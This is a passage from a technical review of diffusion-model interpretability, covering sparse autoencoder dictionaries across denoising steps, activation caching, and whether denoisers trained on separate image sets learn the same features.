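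Researchers have built dictionaries for the denoising process in four ways, and each defines "the same feature" differently. If a network represents "dog" by the direction (1, 0) in the early steps and by (0, 1) in the late ones, whether these count as the same feature depends on the definition.

- With one dictionary per step, the two directions are entries in unrelated lists.
- A single dictionary shared by all steps contains both directions. One is active early and the other late, so the early feature seems to be replaced.
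- A step-conditioned dictionary is a shared dictionary whose encoder also receives the current step. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, rescale and shift each activation by amounts that depend on the step, which reduced the reconstruction error slightly. This can absorb changes in the size and offset of activations, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) would probably remain two features.
- A trajectory dictionary joins the activations from several steps into one long vector, here (1, 0, 0, 1). "Dog" is then a single feature whose direction changes along the way, so it seems to persist.

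The same network behaviour can look as if features persist or are replaced between steps, depending on the dictionary used to identify them. Researchers who claim that a feature carries over need to specify whether its direction stayed the same or only its meaning did.

### Reusing a dictionary from a single step

Surkov and colleagues trained dictionaries only on SDXL Turbo in one-step mode, then applied them unchanged to longer runs. On 100 generated images, the explained variance stayed high throughout Turbo's four-step mode and the 20 steps of ordinary Stable Diffusion XL. They also measured the cosine similarity between feature activations at consecutive steps and found that the set of active features settled quickly, then changed little for most of the run.

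These results are weaker evidence about early steps than they seem, because one-step activations already include details that an ordinary model adds late. The dictionaries in this test also allowed 160 active features per location, enough to approximate many activations they were not trained on.

Comparing each step only with its neighbour also hides slow change. If the vector of feature activations turned by 18 degrees at every step, always in the same plane, neighbouring steps would have a cosine similarity of 0.95. After five steps, the vector's similarity to its starting position would be 0.

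### Predicting each step from the last

In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung and colleagues measured how much of each step's activation follows from the previous one. They generated 50,000 training images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recorded the middle block's update at six points spaced ten steps apart in a 50-step run. On the model's standard schedule, the noise levels at these points are about 13, 5.1, 2.3, 1.2, 0.6 and almost 0. Each of the 64 image locations gives a trajectory of six 1,280-entry vectors.

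After standardising every channel, the researchers fitted a linear map for each location and each pair of neighbouring points. The map predicts the next activation, and the remainder is whatever it misses:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

On images not used for fitting, the linear prediction alone explained 67% of the variance at the five later points, while copying the previous activation explained 57%. The second figure is the better guide to how much stays the same, because a linear map can turn one direction into another. In the dog example, it could predict (0, 1) from (1, 0) perfectly even though the direction had changed.

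Neither figure shows how much of the first step's content reaches the last step. In the simplest case, a single number has a correlation of 0.82 with its value at the previous step. Each value then explains 0.82² ≈ 0.67 of the variance of the next, and the first explains only about 0.14 of the variance of the sixth. Real activations have many directions, and some may persist much longer than others.

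Yeung and colleagues also compared the middle-block activations at all 50 steps. Activations from the first 10 to 15 steps resembled one another, as did those from the remaining steps, which differed mainly in scale. The boundary between the two groups is at a noise level of roughly 3 to 5, within the stage in which Tinaz and colleagues could still move objects. By this measure, the middle block's content changes clearly once, fairly early.

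### Training on the remainder

A dictionary trained directly on these trajectories spends much of its capacity on content that is merely carried forward. Yeung and colleagues' method, ReSAE (residualized temporal sparse autoencoder), instead trains on the first activation and the five remainders. A sequence of single numbers shows the difference. Take the activations

(8, 4, 2, 6, 3, 1.5)

and a rule that predicts each value as half the previous one. The first activation and the remainders are

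(8, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0)

Something new arrives at the fourth point. In the raw sequence, it adds 5, 2.5 and 1.25 to the last three values, so a feature that represents it has to cover all three points. In the second sequence, it appears only at the fourth point.

ReSAE's dictionary has 3,840 features, of which an average of 50 are active per trajectory. Each feature has one activation for the whole run and a separate piece of its direction for each point. The table compares ReSAE with three other designs of similar sparsity. The per-step dictionaries here also use remainders, unlike those of Tinaz and colleagues. The last two columns come from a prompt-switch test, described below, in which guessing scores 0.25.

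| Dictionary | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, remainders | Switch located, all features | Switch located, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Raw trajectories | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| One per step, on remainders | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Shared by all steps | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

ReSAE reconstructs the remainders better than the raw trajectory dictionary does, but it reconstructs the activations worse. The two dictionaries differ only in which errors training penalises. An error in one of ReSAE's remainders also carries into every later activation rebuilt from it. When the researchers supplied the true previous activation at each point, linear prediction alone explained 0.67 of the variance. The raw dictionary raised this to 0.72, and ReSAE to 0.76.

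The raw dictionary is weakest late in the run. It explains 0.53 of the variance in the first activation but only 0.03 in the last remainder, while ReSAE explains 0.49 and 0.25. Ordinary explained variance would therefore favor the raw dictionary, even though it misses almost everything that enters in the final steps.

Most ReSAE features also act mainly at a single transition between points. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the change in their direction occurs there, compared with 4% for the raw dictionary. This measure favours ReSAE because it counts only change that the linear maps do not predict. With plain differences between neighbouring points, the figures are 59% and 37%, a much smaller lead for ReSAE.

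The example features sound plausible, but a feature that acts at one moment can still be hard to name. The images that most strongly activate an early feature all have a woman as the main subject. A middle feature responds to the fronts of houses with a lawn or driveway. It appears between the second and third points and then persists. However, the highest-ranked middle candidate had no clear location in the image. A late feature responds to necklaces on display busts, but it was the only one of eight candidates whose top images shared an object.

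### Switching the prompt partway through

Yeung and colleagues made changes at known times to test whether ReSAE's features record when content appears. They used 290 prompt pairs from the benchmark that Surkov and colleagues built.

1. Generate an image with the first prompt of the pair, such as one about a cat.
2. Start again from the same noise, but switch to the second prompt, such as one about a tiger, at step 9, 19, 29 or 39 of 50.
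3. Compute the feature activations for both runs, subtract them and average the difference over the region of the edited object.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict from this difference which of the four steps the switch happened at.

Using all its features, ReSAE located the switch in 45% of cases, compared with 31% for the raw trajectory dictionary. Early switches change the image more, so a classifier can beat chance from the size of the difference alone. When the researchers rescaled every difference to the same length, accuracy fell to 27% for the raw dictionary, barely above chance, and rose to 54% for ReSAE. Accuracy with the original activations was 60% under the same rescaling, so ReSAE preserves most of the timing information that a linear classifier can extract from them.

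The per-step dictionaries did best, at 63%, but this is because each of their features belongs to one point in the run, so a list of the changed features already reveals the time. With only the five most informative features, they did about as well as ReSAE.

In a second analysis, the researchers estimated the switch without a classifier, using the timing of the five features whose activations had changed most. The estimate was right 60% of the time with ReSAE and 25% with the raw dictionary. This result depends heavily on the procedure. ReSAE's accuracy fell to 46% with plain differences instead of remainders, and the version that the researchers had specified in advance, which used the classifier's five features, was right only about a third of the time.

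A classifier using five of the same features could hardly distinguish the kinds of edit, such as a change of colour from a change of object. Its AUROC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the original activations reached only 0.57, so the middle block may not hold this information in a form that such a simple classifier can use.

The researchers repeated the test on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images of ImageNet classes. They recorded one of its 28 layers at five points and switched the class label at one of three. A classifier using five ReSAE features located the switch in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for five features from a step-conditioned dictionary modelled on *TIDE* and 33% for guessing. But using only the size of the change, a single number, was enough to locate the switch in 85% of cases for ReSAE and 90% for the other dictionary.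 When the researchers rescaled the data to remove differences in size, the two dictionaries were level with five features, although ReSAE kept a large lead when the classifier could use all of them. The method therefore works on a transformer, but the class-switch test is too easy to show much about its features.

Linear prediction explained 43% of the variance of later points on the transformer, less than on Stable Diffusion. The two runs also differ in the number of steps, the spacing of the recorded points, the guidance strength and the kind of layer, so the gap is not evidence that features carry over less from step to step in transformers. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer of each model and trained each dictionary once.

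### One dictionary for four blocks and fifty steps

Where ReSAE allows a feature's direction to change over time, *SharedSAE* keeps it fixed. Lei and Yao trained a single dictionary of 10,240 features on Stable Diffusion XL, using all 50 steps and the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues had chosen. For an update x from block b at step t, the encoder computes

z = TopK(ReLU(E(A_b(x/s_b)) + c_t + c_{b,t}))

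Here s_b is the typical size of block b's updates, A_b is a small linear adjustment for that block, and E is the shared encoder. The offset c_t depends on the step, and c_{b,t} depends on both the block and the step. The formula omits two constant offsets. TopK keeps 20 features. Each feature, such as feature 6223, has the same decoder direction in every block and at every step.

Blocks share features partly because of the training objective. Lei and Yao added a penalty that pulls each block's average feature activations towards those of the middle block. Without the adjustments A_b, the dictionary also became much more repetitive, with its directions equivalent to about 187 independent ones instead of 433. No penalty pulls different steps together, so the dictionary is a fairer test of whether features persist over time than of whether blocks share them.

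To find the features for a concept such as "horse", Lei and Yao compare activations for prompts with and without it, average the difference over a range of steps and keep the ten highest-ranked features. They then repeat the search after changing one thing and compute the Jaccard overlap between the two lists. Two lists that share 7 features contain 13 different features in total, so their overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. An overlap J between lists of ten corresponds to 20J/(1 + J) shared features. The table applies this formula to averages over eight concepts, so the counts are approximate.

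| What changed | SharedSAE overlap | Features shared, of 10 | Baseline overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The half of the prompts used | 0.811 | 9.0 | 0.803 |
| The range of steps | 0.735 | 8.5 | not applicable |
| The random seeds | 0.525 | 6.9 | 0.737 |

Searching a different range of steps changes one or two of the ten features, while using different random seeds changes about three, so the lists depend more on which images the model generates than on the range of steps. However, Lei and Yao don't state how far they moved the range, and a small move would leave most steps in both searches. Removing the step-dependent offsets lowered the overlap only from 0.735 to 0.720, or about a tenth of a feature.

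The baseline is a separate dictionary for each of the four blocks, trained in the style of Surkov and colleagues. It processed SDXL Turbo's activations from a single step without guidance, while SharedSAE processed activations from 50 steps of the full model. The gap in the last row could therefore come from the model, the number of steps or the dictionary. Any of these could also explain the difference in reconstruction, where SharedSAE left 0.400 of the variance unexplained and the baseline 0.492.

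### Which features drop out

The ten-feature lists average over many steps, which hides changes from one step to the next. Lei and Yao therefore also ranked features at individual steps and compared the top five with those at the first step. In down.2.1, the encoder block that influences composition, the average overlap over 340 cases fell from 0.746 to 0.485 as denoising proceeded. The other three blocks showed the same decline.

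The paper doesn't specify whether this overlap is a Jaccard value or the fraction of the five features that match. If it is a Jaccard value, about 3.3 of the five leading features at the first step are still among the leading five when the image is finished, compared with about 2.4 if it is a fraction.

As the early features fade, others become more active, often in a different part of the network. For the concepts train, bench, horse and airplane, Lei and Yao plotted a high-ranking feature from down.2.1 and one from up.0.1, a decoder block that influences colour and texture. The down.2.1 features were active early and then declined, while the up.0.1 features rose later and overtook them. For most concepts, down.2.1 remained the largest contributor, but its share shrank.

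This evidence has two gaps. The offset c_t raises or lowers each feature's score according to the step, so some features may enter or leave the top five because the offset changed, even if the block's activity did not. Lei and Yao also don't compare the features of different concepts or images at the same pair of steps. Some of the 0.485 could therefore come from features active for most pictures, although their search for concept features excludes any active more than 90% of the time.

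Features that persist can still have different effects at different steps. Lei and Yao derive this from their model. If someone raises feature j by a small amount Δz in one block, the network's noise estimate changes by approximately

J · D_j · s_b · Δz

where D_j is the feature's direction and J is a matrix that describes how the rest of the network responds to a small change in the block's output. D_j is constant, but J depends on the noise level, the image so far and the prompt. Hence a direction that moves an object at high noise may only adjust its texture later.

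Yeung and colleagues ran a rough test of whether first-step directions remain useful for editing. They trained a dictionary only on the first of their six points, reused it at every step to push images towards a new prompt, and measured the gain in CLIP similarity at a fixed amount of distortion. The gain was 0.135, compared with 0.184 for ReSAE and 0.139 for a method that uses the difference between two sets of activations instead of a dictionary. All three estimates are too uncertain for the ranking to mean much. First-step directions did work later in the run, but so did the activation difference.

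### Caching activations between steps

A denoiser repeats much the same calculation dozens of times, so engineers speed up image generation by storing some layers' outputs at one step and reusing them at the next. *DeepCache* (2023) reuses a U-Net's deep, high-level activations and recomputes only the shallow layers, which handle fine detail. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) reports that activations in the encoder and middle block change little between neighbouring steps, while those in the decoder change much more, so its method runs the encoder once for several decoder steps. *Cache Me if You Can* (2023) reuses the outputs of individual U-Net blocks.

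Reusing activations works only across nearby denoising steps. *A Survey on Cache Methods in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes activations as stable over short intervals but drifting significantly over longer ones. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), quality suffers when the gap between steps widens or when activations are changing quickly. Newer methods therefore choose when to recompute. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists signals used for this choice, including the amount of motion in a video and how much the network's inputs have changed.

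Yeung and colleagues' data give an idea of how much activations in Stable Diffusion's middle block drift between steps. They replaced each activation with the most recent stored one, scaled for the best fit. The average squared error was 4.8% of the activations' squared size when they stored every fifth step, 14.2% for every tenth and 41.4% for every 25th.

Some methods extrapolate the stored activations instead of copying them. If a value went from 4 to 5, the simplest extrapolation predicts 6. *CacheScope* (2026) found limited and inconsistent gains from anything more complex than a stable first-order prediction of this kind. This agrees with ReSAE's finding that a linear rule captures most of the continuity between neighbouring points.

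*Faster Diffusion* found a nearly constant encoder, while Lei and Yao found features being replaced by others in an encoder block. Both results can hold because caching requires only neighbouring steps to be similar, and small changes at each step can add up to a large one over the whole run.

Similarity between neighbouring steps is weak evidence that a network has learned reusable features. In a deterministic sampler that moves from σ = 15 to σ = 13, the new input is 87% of the old one plus 13% of the denoiser's output. At that noise level the output is nearly blank, so the network receives almost the same noise pattern at both steps, slightly fainter the second time. A network with random weights would also produce similar activations for these inputs. A useful control would measure how well an untrained denoiser's activations at one step predict its activations at the next.

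### Separate networks for high and low noise

Other diffusion systems use different weights for different stages of generation. Nvidia's eDiff-I, a text-to-image system from 2022, has a separate denoiser for each stage. Its developers had noticed that the prompt strongly affected the network's output early in generation but had almost no effect later. Stable Diffusion XL has an optional second model, the refiner, specialised for low noise levels. Wan 2.2, a video generator that Alibaba released in 2025, has one large network for high noise and another for low noise.

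These designs suggest that using one set of weights for both layout and details is a compromise, but they don't show that the two tasks share no features. eDiff-I first trained a single network on all noise levels, then copied it and specialised each copy, so the copies started with the same features. Two networks also have twice as many weights as one, with no more computation per step, and the extra capacity could explain some of the improvement.

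eDiff-I's specialised networks began as one model trained on all noise levels. This shared start would also reconcile them with Li and colleagues' finding that one shared model gave better probe results than ten separate autoencoders. Comparing the specialists' features after the split would show how many of the shared features each one kept, a more direct test than comparing image quality.

### What stays and what is replaced

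An object's position and rough shape persist the most from step to step. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a horse or a motorcycle, the network often generated something else, such as a person, in the same place and with a similar outline. The prompt switches of Yeung and colleagues show roughly when content becomes hard to change. They measured the change within the edited region by LPIPS distance, whose 90th percentile was 0.63 for switches at σ of about 5, 0.40 at 2.3, 0.15 at 1.2 and 0.04 at 0.6. Once σ is near 1, even a contradictory prompt changes the object very little.

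This content, such as where the horse stands, lasts longer than most of the features that first represent it. In SharedSAE, around half of the leading first-step features are no longer among the leading features later, and for some objects the most active features shift from encoder blocks to decoder blocks. In ReSAE, new features for fine details such as jewellery appear at the end of the run.

Some of this turnover may come from changes in the image rather than in how the network represents it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the middle-block code they measured largely kept its direction when the photograph stayed fixed. Running SharedSAE on noisy copies of one finished image would separate the two causes. If the top-five overlap with the highest noise level stayed well above 0.485, most of the turnover during generation would come from changes in the image.

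## Whether networks trained on different images learn the same features

Each dictionary and label described so far comes from a single trained network. If networks trained on different photographs learned different features, each label would describe only its own network, not what denoisers learn in general. Researchers have mostly studied this question by comparing the outputs that different networks produce from the same noise, as outlined earlier.

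### Two denoisers with no images in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*. They removed near-duplicates from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and drew two sets with no images in common. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million weights on each set, using faces shrunk to 80×80 pixels, and repeated the experiment with sets of 1 to 100,000 faces. Three of the four researchers later wrote the ImageNet study of the middle block.

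With 1 to 100 faces per training set, each of the two networks reproduced its own training images, so the same noise led to two different faces. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these no longer resembled the images in either training set.

The nearly identical samples are stronger evidence than the usual comparison of errors on training and new images. Those errors also matched at 100,000 faces, at every noise level, but two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average error. If their samples are nearly identical, the networks must compute nearly the same function, at least on the images they process during generation.

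The experiment covers less of the early range than it seems to. Generation starts at σ = 1 with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to σ = 2 on the −1 to 1 scale used by Karras and colleagues, who start at σ = 80. Broad structures in a face are already partly recoverable at σ = 2, so generation skips the stage at which the best output is close to the average face.

The sampler also adds fresh noise at every step. With the published settings, about 85% of the noise in the image is new by the time σ has fallen from 1 to 0.9. Two runs that shared only their starting noise would soon have mostly different noise, so the nearly identical faces suggest that the runs shared the added noise too. This matters because *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) reports that sharing the added noise can make two models generate highly similar images even when their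 training sets are small, and that no similarity arose when the added noise differed.

Shared noise can't be the whole explanation, however, because networks trained on 100 faces still produced different pictures from the same noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained two convolutional networks of a second kind, each on its own set of 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32×32 pixels, and sampled from them without adding noise after the start. The two networks again produced nearly identical images.

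A few pairs of faces still differed at 100,000 training images. For one such pair, the researchers plotted each network's estimate of the clean face at successive denoising steps. The estimates matched at first and separated around the middle of the run. This is only one example, but it suggests that the networks agree in the first steps even when their final images differ.

### The patterns that survive denoising

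It is surprising that the networks agree after training on only 100,000 images, because an 80×80 image has 6,400 pixel values and the number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution grows exponentially with the number of values. Kadkhodaie and colleagues argue that the network's design and training restrict it to a narrow class of functions, so two networks with the same restrictions learn the same function from a modest number of images.

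To describe that class, they examined how a small change in the noisy image y changes the network's output f(y). The table of all these effects, pixel by pixel, is called the Jacobian. Its eigenvectors are patterns e₁, e₂, … with a simple property: adding a little of pattern eₖ to the input adds λₖ times as much of the same pattern to the output. These networks have no additive constants, so the output can be written exactly in terms of the patterns:

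f(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ

Here ⟨y, eₖ⟩ measures how much of pattern eₖ the noisy image contains. The network therefore splits the image into patterns, shrinks each by its factor λₖ and adds the results. The older denoising methods described earlier do the same with a fixed set of patterns, but in the network both the patterns and the factors depend on the noisy image.

If a pattern has strength c in the clean image, the factor that gives the smallest average error is

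λ = c² / (c² + σ²)

At σ = 1, a pattern of strength 3 should keep 90% of its size and one of strength 0.5 only 20%.

For a noisy face, the patterns with the largest factors were waves that ran along the contours of the face or filled its smooth regions. The waves became finer as the factors fell. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. To test whether networks favour such patterns, they trained networks on three kinds of image.

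- **Smooth regions with smooth edges.** Mathematicians already know that patterns of this kind are close to optimal for such images, and how fast the error should fall as the noise decreases. For one class of images, halving the noise should divide the squared error by about 3. The networks came close to the predicted rates.
- **Disks.** Each image showed a disk that varied only in position, size and the brightness of the disk and the background. An ideal denoiser would keep just five patterns at low noise. The network kept those five, but it also kept waves along the disk's edge and across the background, and it performed worse than the ideal.
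- **Shuffled faces.** The researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same random order. An ideal denoiser would do as well as before, since it could undo the rearrangement. The network did much worse.

The disks are the best evidence for the argument because the network used wave patterns even where they made its output worse. However, the researchers don't define the class mathematically, and these tests used convolutional networks, whose layers combine neighbouring pixels.

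For the ideal denoiser, the Jacobian equals the covariance of the possible clean images given the noisy one, divided by σ². In the earliest steps, the noise is so strong that almost any clean image remains possible, so this covariance is close to that of the whole dataset. The patterns are then close to the dataset's principal components and nearly the same for every input. Two large sets of faces have nearly the same principal components, so networks trained on them should use similar patterns at these steps.

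### Agreement at high and low noise

*Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (Pavlova and Wei, 2025) repeated the face experiment and extended it to two other objectives that train the network to estimate the score directly. Pairs of networks, with each network trained on 100,000 faces, again produced similar images from the same noise.

Instead of starting from pure noise, they then added different amounts of noise to 200 clean images and ran both networks on the results. The two runs moved closer together during denoising when the added noise was large, but moved apart when it was small. The vectors the networks predicted for removing the noise had a high cosine similarity at σ = 1 but only 0.55 at σ = 0.001. Networks trained on fewer images disagreed more at every noise level.

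The high similarity at σ = 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The vector being compared is the network's output minus its noisy input, and at σ = 1 it consists mostly of noise that both networks received. If pixels vary around the average face with a standard deviation of 0.25, two networks that returned completely unrelated faces would still have vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.94. Comparing the outputs themselves, minus the average face, would be fairer.

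The low figure at σ = 0.001 was measured with noise only a quarter of a grey level in size, since neighbouring levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. Pavlova and Wei found that at σ = 0.05 the network hardly brought images closer to the clean originals, and that below this level it moved them further away. At such low noise, each network's errors are large compared with the noise it has to remove, and the errors of different networks need not match. The result limits the claim that the networks learn the same function at every noise level, but the disagreement affects the last steps of generation and leaves the early steps largely unaffected.

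Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, used a standard sampler and a standard U-Net that receives the noise level, and trained four pairs of networks at each training set size. The networks again went from memorising to agreeing as the training set grew, so this change doesn't depend on the unusual network or sampler of the 2023 paper.

They also measured separately three things that the original experiment ran together:

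- Memorisation, m, is the similarity between a generated image and the closest training image.
- Convergence, q, is the similarity between the images that two networks make from the same noise.
- Latent recovery, Q, measures whether the two models agree on the most important direction of variation in the data, such as lighting or pose.

To see how these can come apart, they analysed a simple generator that learns only the covariance of its training data. The data have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + β. If n is the number of training examples and d the number of dimensions, the two models agree on the special direction only if

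n/d > 1/β²

For β = 0.5, that requires more than four examples per dimension. With three per dimension, q is already about 0.91, but Q is essentially zero. The two models produce very similar outputs from the same noise, yet they have learned essentially nothing in common about the one direction that organises the data. That direction barely affects q, which averages over very many directions. Depending on β, the models can also recover the direction before their outputs become similar.

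This comparison is harder with photographs because a few coarse patterns vary much more than the rest, and two models agree on them almost immediately. Maillard and Goldt split each image into waves of different frequencies, rescaled them to equal variance and looked for the strongest remaining correlation. The two models' agreement on that correlation jumped as the training set grew, both for images from Maillard and Goldt's own networks and for images from the 2023 experiment.

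As a control, the simple generator received CelebA images with every wave shifted by a random amount. This destroys the relations between waves that make up a face but leaves the strength of each frequency unchanged. The convergence score stayed the same, while agreement on the rescaled correlation stayed near zero. Two models can therefore agree closely on the convergence score even when the images contain no recognisable faces.

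These scores apply to finished images, so they don't show at which denoising step each kind of agreement arises. Still, they show that high overall similarity is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same meaningful factors.

### What the mean and covariance explain

The simple generator suggests a cheap explanation for agreement in real networks: both training sets have nearly the same mean μ and covariance Σ. If the data followed a bell curve with this mean and covariance, the best denoiser would be

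D(y; σ) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

as *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) sets out. Along a principal component with variance v, this formula multiplies the input's distance from the mean by v/(v + σ²). At σ = 10, a component with variance 100, such as overall brightness, keeps half its size. A fine detail with variance 1 keeps about 1%.

This denoiser also gives an exact formula for the finished image. A deterministic sampler that starts at noise level σ_T multiplies the starting noise along each component by √(v/(v + σ_T²)), where v is the component's variance. Suppose a component has variance 100, and so a standard deviation of 10, and sampling starts at σ_T = 80. If the starting noise along this component is +40, which is half of the noise's standard deviation, the finished image ends up about 5 above the mean, which is half of the component's standard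 deviation. The noise thus sets how many standard deviations the image lies from the mean along each component, and the dataset supplies only the scale. Two large sets of faces have nearly the same components and scales, so the same noise produces nearly the same picture.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, compared this formula with trained networks. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces at 32×32 pixels. With a deterministic sampler, all four networks made similar images from the same noise. The formula produced nearly identical images for the two sets, and these looked like the networks' images. Since the U-Nets and transformers made similar images, the inductive biases of convolutional layers can't be the only reason that denoisers converge.

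They then sorted the images along one principal component to create two sets with different means or variances. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less. This supports the explanation, although the sorting also made the sets differ in what the photographs show, not just in their mean and covariance.

The original experiments split one dataset at random, so "different images" means different samples from the same source. This test shows how much that matters. The original experiments don't support the much stronger claim that a network trained on faces would agree with one trained on landscapes.

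The theory also predicts that two denoisers will disagree most on components whose variance is close to an adjusted noise variance, which is slightly larger than σ² because the training set is finite. Both networks keep components whose variance is far above the noise and remove those far below it. Two simple denoisers trained on 1,000 faces each differed in broad patches of light and dark at high noise and in fine highlights at low noise. Denoisers can therefore still disagree at high noise, but the components that matter there need fewer images to learn.

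In real networks, the formula accounts for much of the resemblance but leaves a good deal of the variation from image to image unexplained. Wang and colleagues trained U-Nets on several datasets, with 300 to 30,000 images per set. Networks trained on up to 1,000 images largely memorised them. In the larger sets, more data mainly reduced disagreement along the strongest components, as the theory predicts. With 30,000 faces at 64×64 pixels, the theory partly predicted which starting noises would give the most different pictures (rank correlation 0.33), but the differences were much larger than it predicted. Images close to the formula's output were also more consistent between networks, but only weakly (correlation 0.24).

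The formula above is most accurate at high noise, where trained diffusion models behave almost as it predicts. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two sets of points in the plane, one with three clusters and the other with two, that have the same mean and covariance. A linear denoiser, which applies only a formula of this kind, can't distinguish them and generates the same bell-shaped cloud for both.

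Subtracting the mean is therefore not enough to make early agreement informative. Two denoisers that had learned only the mean and covariance, which anyone can compute without training a network, would still agree on the first steps. A better test would subtract the full prediction computed from the mean and covariance from both networks' outputs, then compare the remainders. If these still matched at high noise, the networks would share something about faces beyond their average and main directions of variation.

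The formula also isn't the only simple account. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) compares U-Nets and diffusion transformers, trained on separate sets of 10,000 images from four datasets, with an analytical model that uses only local information in the image. The networks' outputs resembled the model's most closely early in training, at a point that varied with the architecture and the dataset. Training time can therefore change which simple account fits a network best.

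### Equal outputs and unequal activations

All these experiments compare what networks produce, and equal outputs don't guarantee shared features. A two-channel example shows how the activations can differ. In network A, the first channel u responds to sky and the second channel v to grass, and the next layer needs 3u + v. Network B has different channels:

r = (u + v)/√2 and s = (u − v)/√2

B's next layer computes 2√2·r + √2·s, which equals 3u + v. The outputs are identical, but no channel of B responds to sky alone. B's activations are A's activations rotated and reflected.

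*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, tend to give the same outputs. Their hidden activity looks different at first, but rotations and reflections can align it accurately. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) explains this mathematically for very wide networks. The activations in each layer are roughly a random rotation of a common set, and the next layer can cancel the rotation. Under this view, two networks can share a representation as a whole even though a label such as "channel 17 responds to lattices" applies to only one of them.

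A direct comparison of activations between denoisers trained on different images is hard to find. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, and it uses measures that ignore rotations. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one computes a table of similarities between images. Entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the activations for images i and j, after subtracting each channel's mean. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables, K and L:

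CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Rotating the activations doesn't change any inner product, so networks A and B above would score exactly 1.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, have similar activations in their early layers. These are the layers nearest the input and are unrelated to early denoising steps. Similarity with untrained networks was much lower, so the resemblance came from training. The paper also points out that two networks agree mainly on a few strong directions, far fewer than the activations have dimensions. Two networks could therefore have a high CKA score and still differ in many weaker features, such as the specialised channels that respond to only a small fraction of images.

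*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) compares the weights of classifiers instead of their activations. The spatial patterns that the filters detect were similar across networks trained on different datasets, and the same patterns appeared even when the training labels were random. How layers combine channels was also strongly correlated between datasets and tasks over a considerable range of layers, but networks of one common design combined channels differently when trained on random labels. Some features therefore seem to come from the images and the architecture regardless of the task, while others depend on the task. These findings may not carry over to denoisers, which are trained on a different task.

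Sparse autoencoders offer another way to compare networks, but their dictionaries vary from one training run to the next. If the dictionaries of two denoisers share half their features, two dictionaries trained on the same denoiser might share no more than that. This baseline depends strongly on dictionary size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that, for dictionaries trained on activations from a Gemini model, 91.8% of the features had a match in a second run when the dictionary had 512 features, but only 54.5% when it had 32,768.

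Training a single dictionary on several networks avoids the matching step. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for several vision models, so that each feature has a counterpart in every model. The features that were most often active in all the models together were also more likely to appear in dictionaries trained on each model alone, which suggests that they are not artifacts of the joint training. But the method favors features that help to reconstruct every model's activity, so it will tend to find shared ones. To estimate how much two denoisers have in common, researchers would also have to report how much of each network's activity the shared features fail to reconstruct.

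The sparse code in the middle block of the ImageNet denoiser is a promising place to start comparing features. Its activations are never negative and only some channels are active for any given image, which rules out many of the rotations that make channels hard to match. For example, rotating the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU can't output the second. If two denoisers both have codes like this, their channels might correspond one to one.

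The two-network experiment on faces already provides suitable pairs of networks. Researchers could feed the same noisy faces to both networks and match each channel in one to the channel in the other that correlates with it best. This comparison would need held-out images and untrained networks. Two networks trained on the same faces from different random weights would show how much agreement to expect at best. At the noise levels of the first steps, researchers would also need to remove the part of each channel's activation that a linear function of the input can predict. Otherwise, two channels could match merely because both track the picture's overall brightness.

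## Image denoisers built as transformers

Wang and colleagues found that U-Nets and transformers trained on faces generate similar images from the same noise. But networks that generate similar images can work quite differently inside, and most of the features described so far come from U-Nets. Newer text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and Flux use diffusion transformers, which have no middle block and usually no skip connections between distant layers.

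### Where to look and how edits spread

A diffusion transformer keeps one vector per image patch, and every block adds something to it. If hₖ is a patch's vector before block k, then

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + αₖ · Fₖ(hₖ, t, c)

where Fₖ is the block's computation, t is the denoising step, c is the prompt or class, and αₖ holds one scaling factor per channel. A small network computes αₖ from t and c, along with numbers that rescale and shift the block's input. This mechanism, adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN), lets the step turn any channel up or down in any block.

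Xu and colleagues had no bottleneck to target, so they sampled five layers, evenly spaced from near the start to near the end. Huang and colleagues trained a dictionary for each of the 28 layers of PixArt, a text-to-image transformer, and made their edits in the second-to-last layer.

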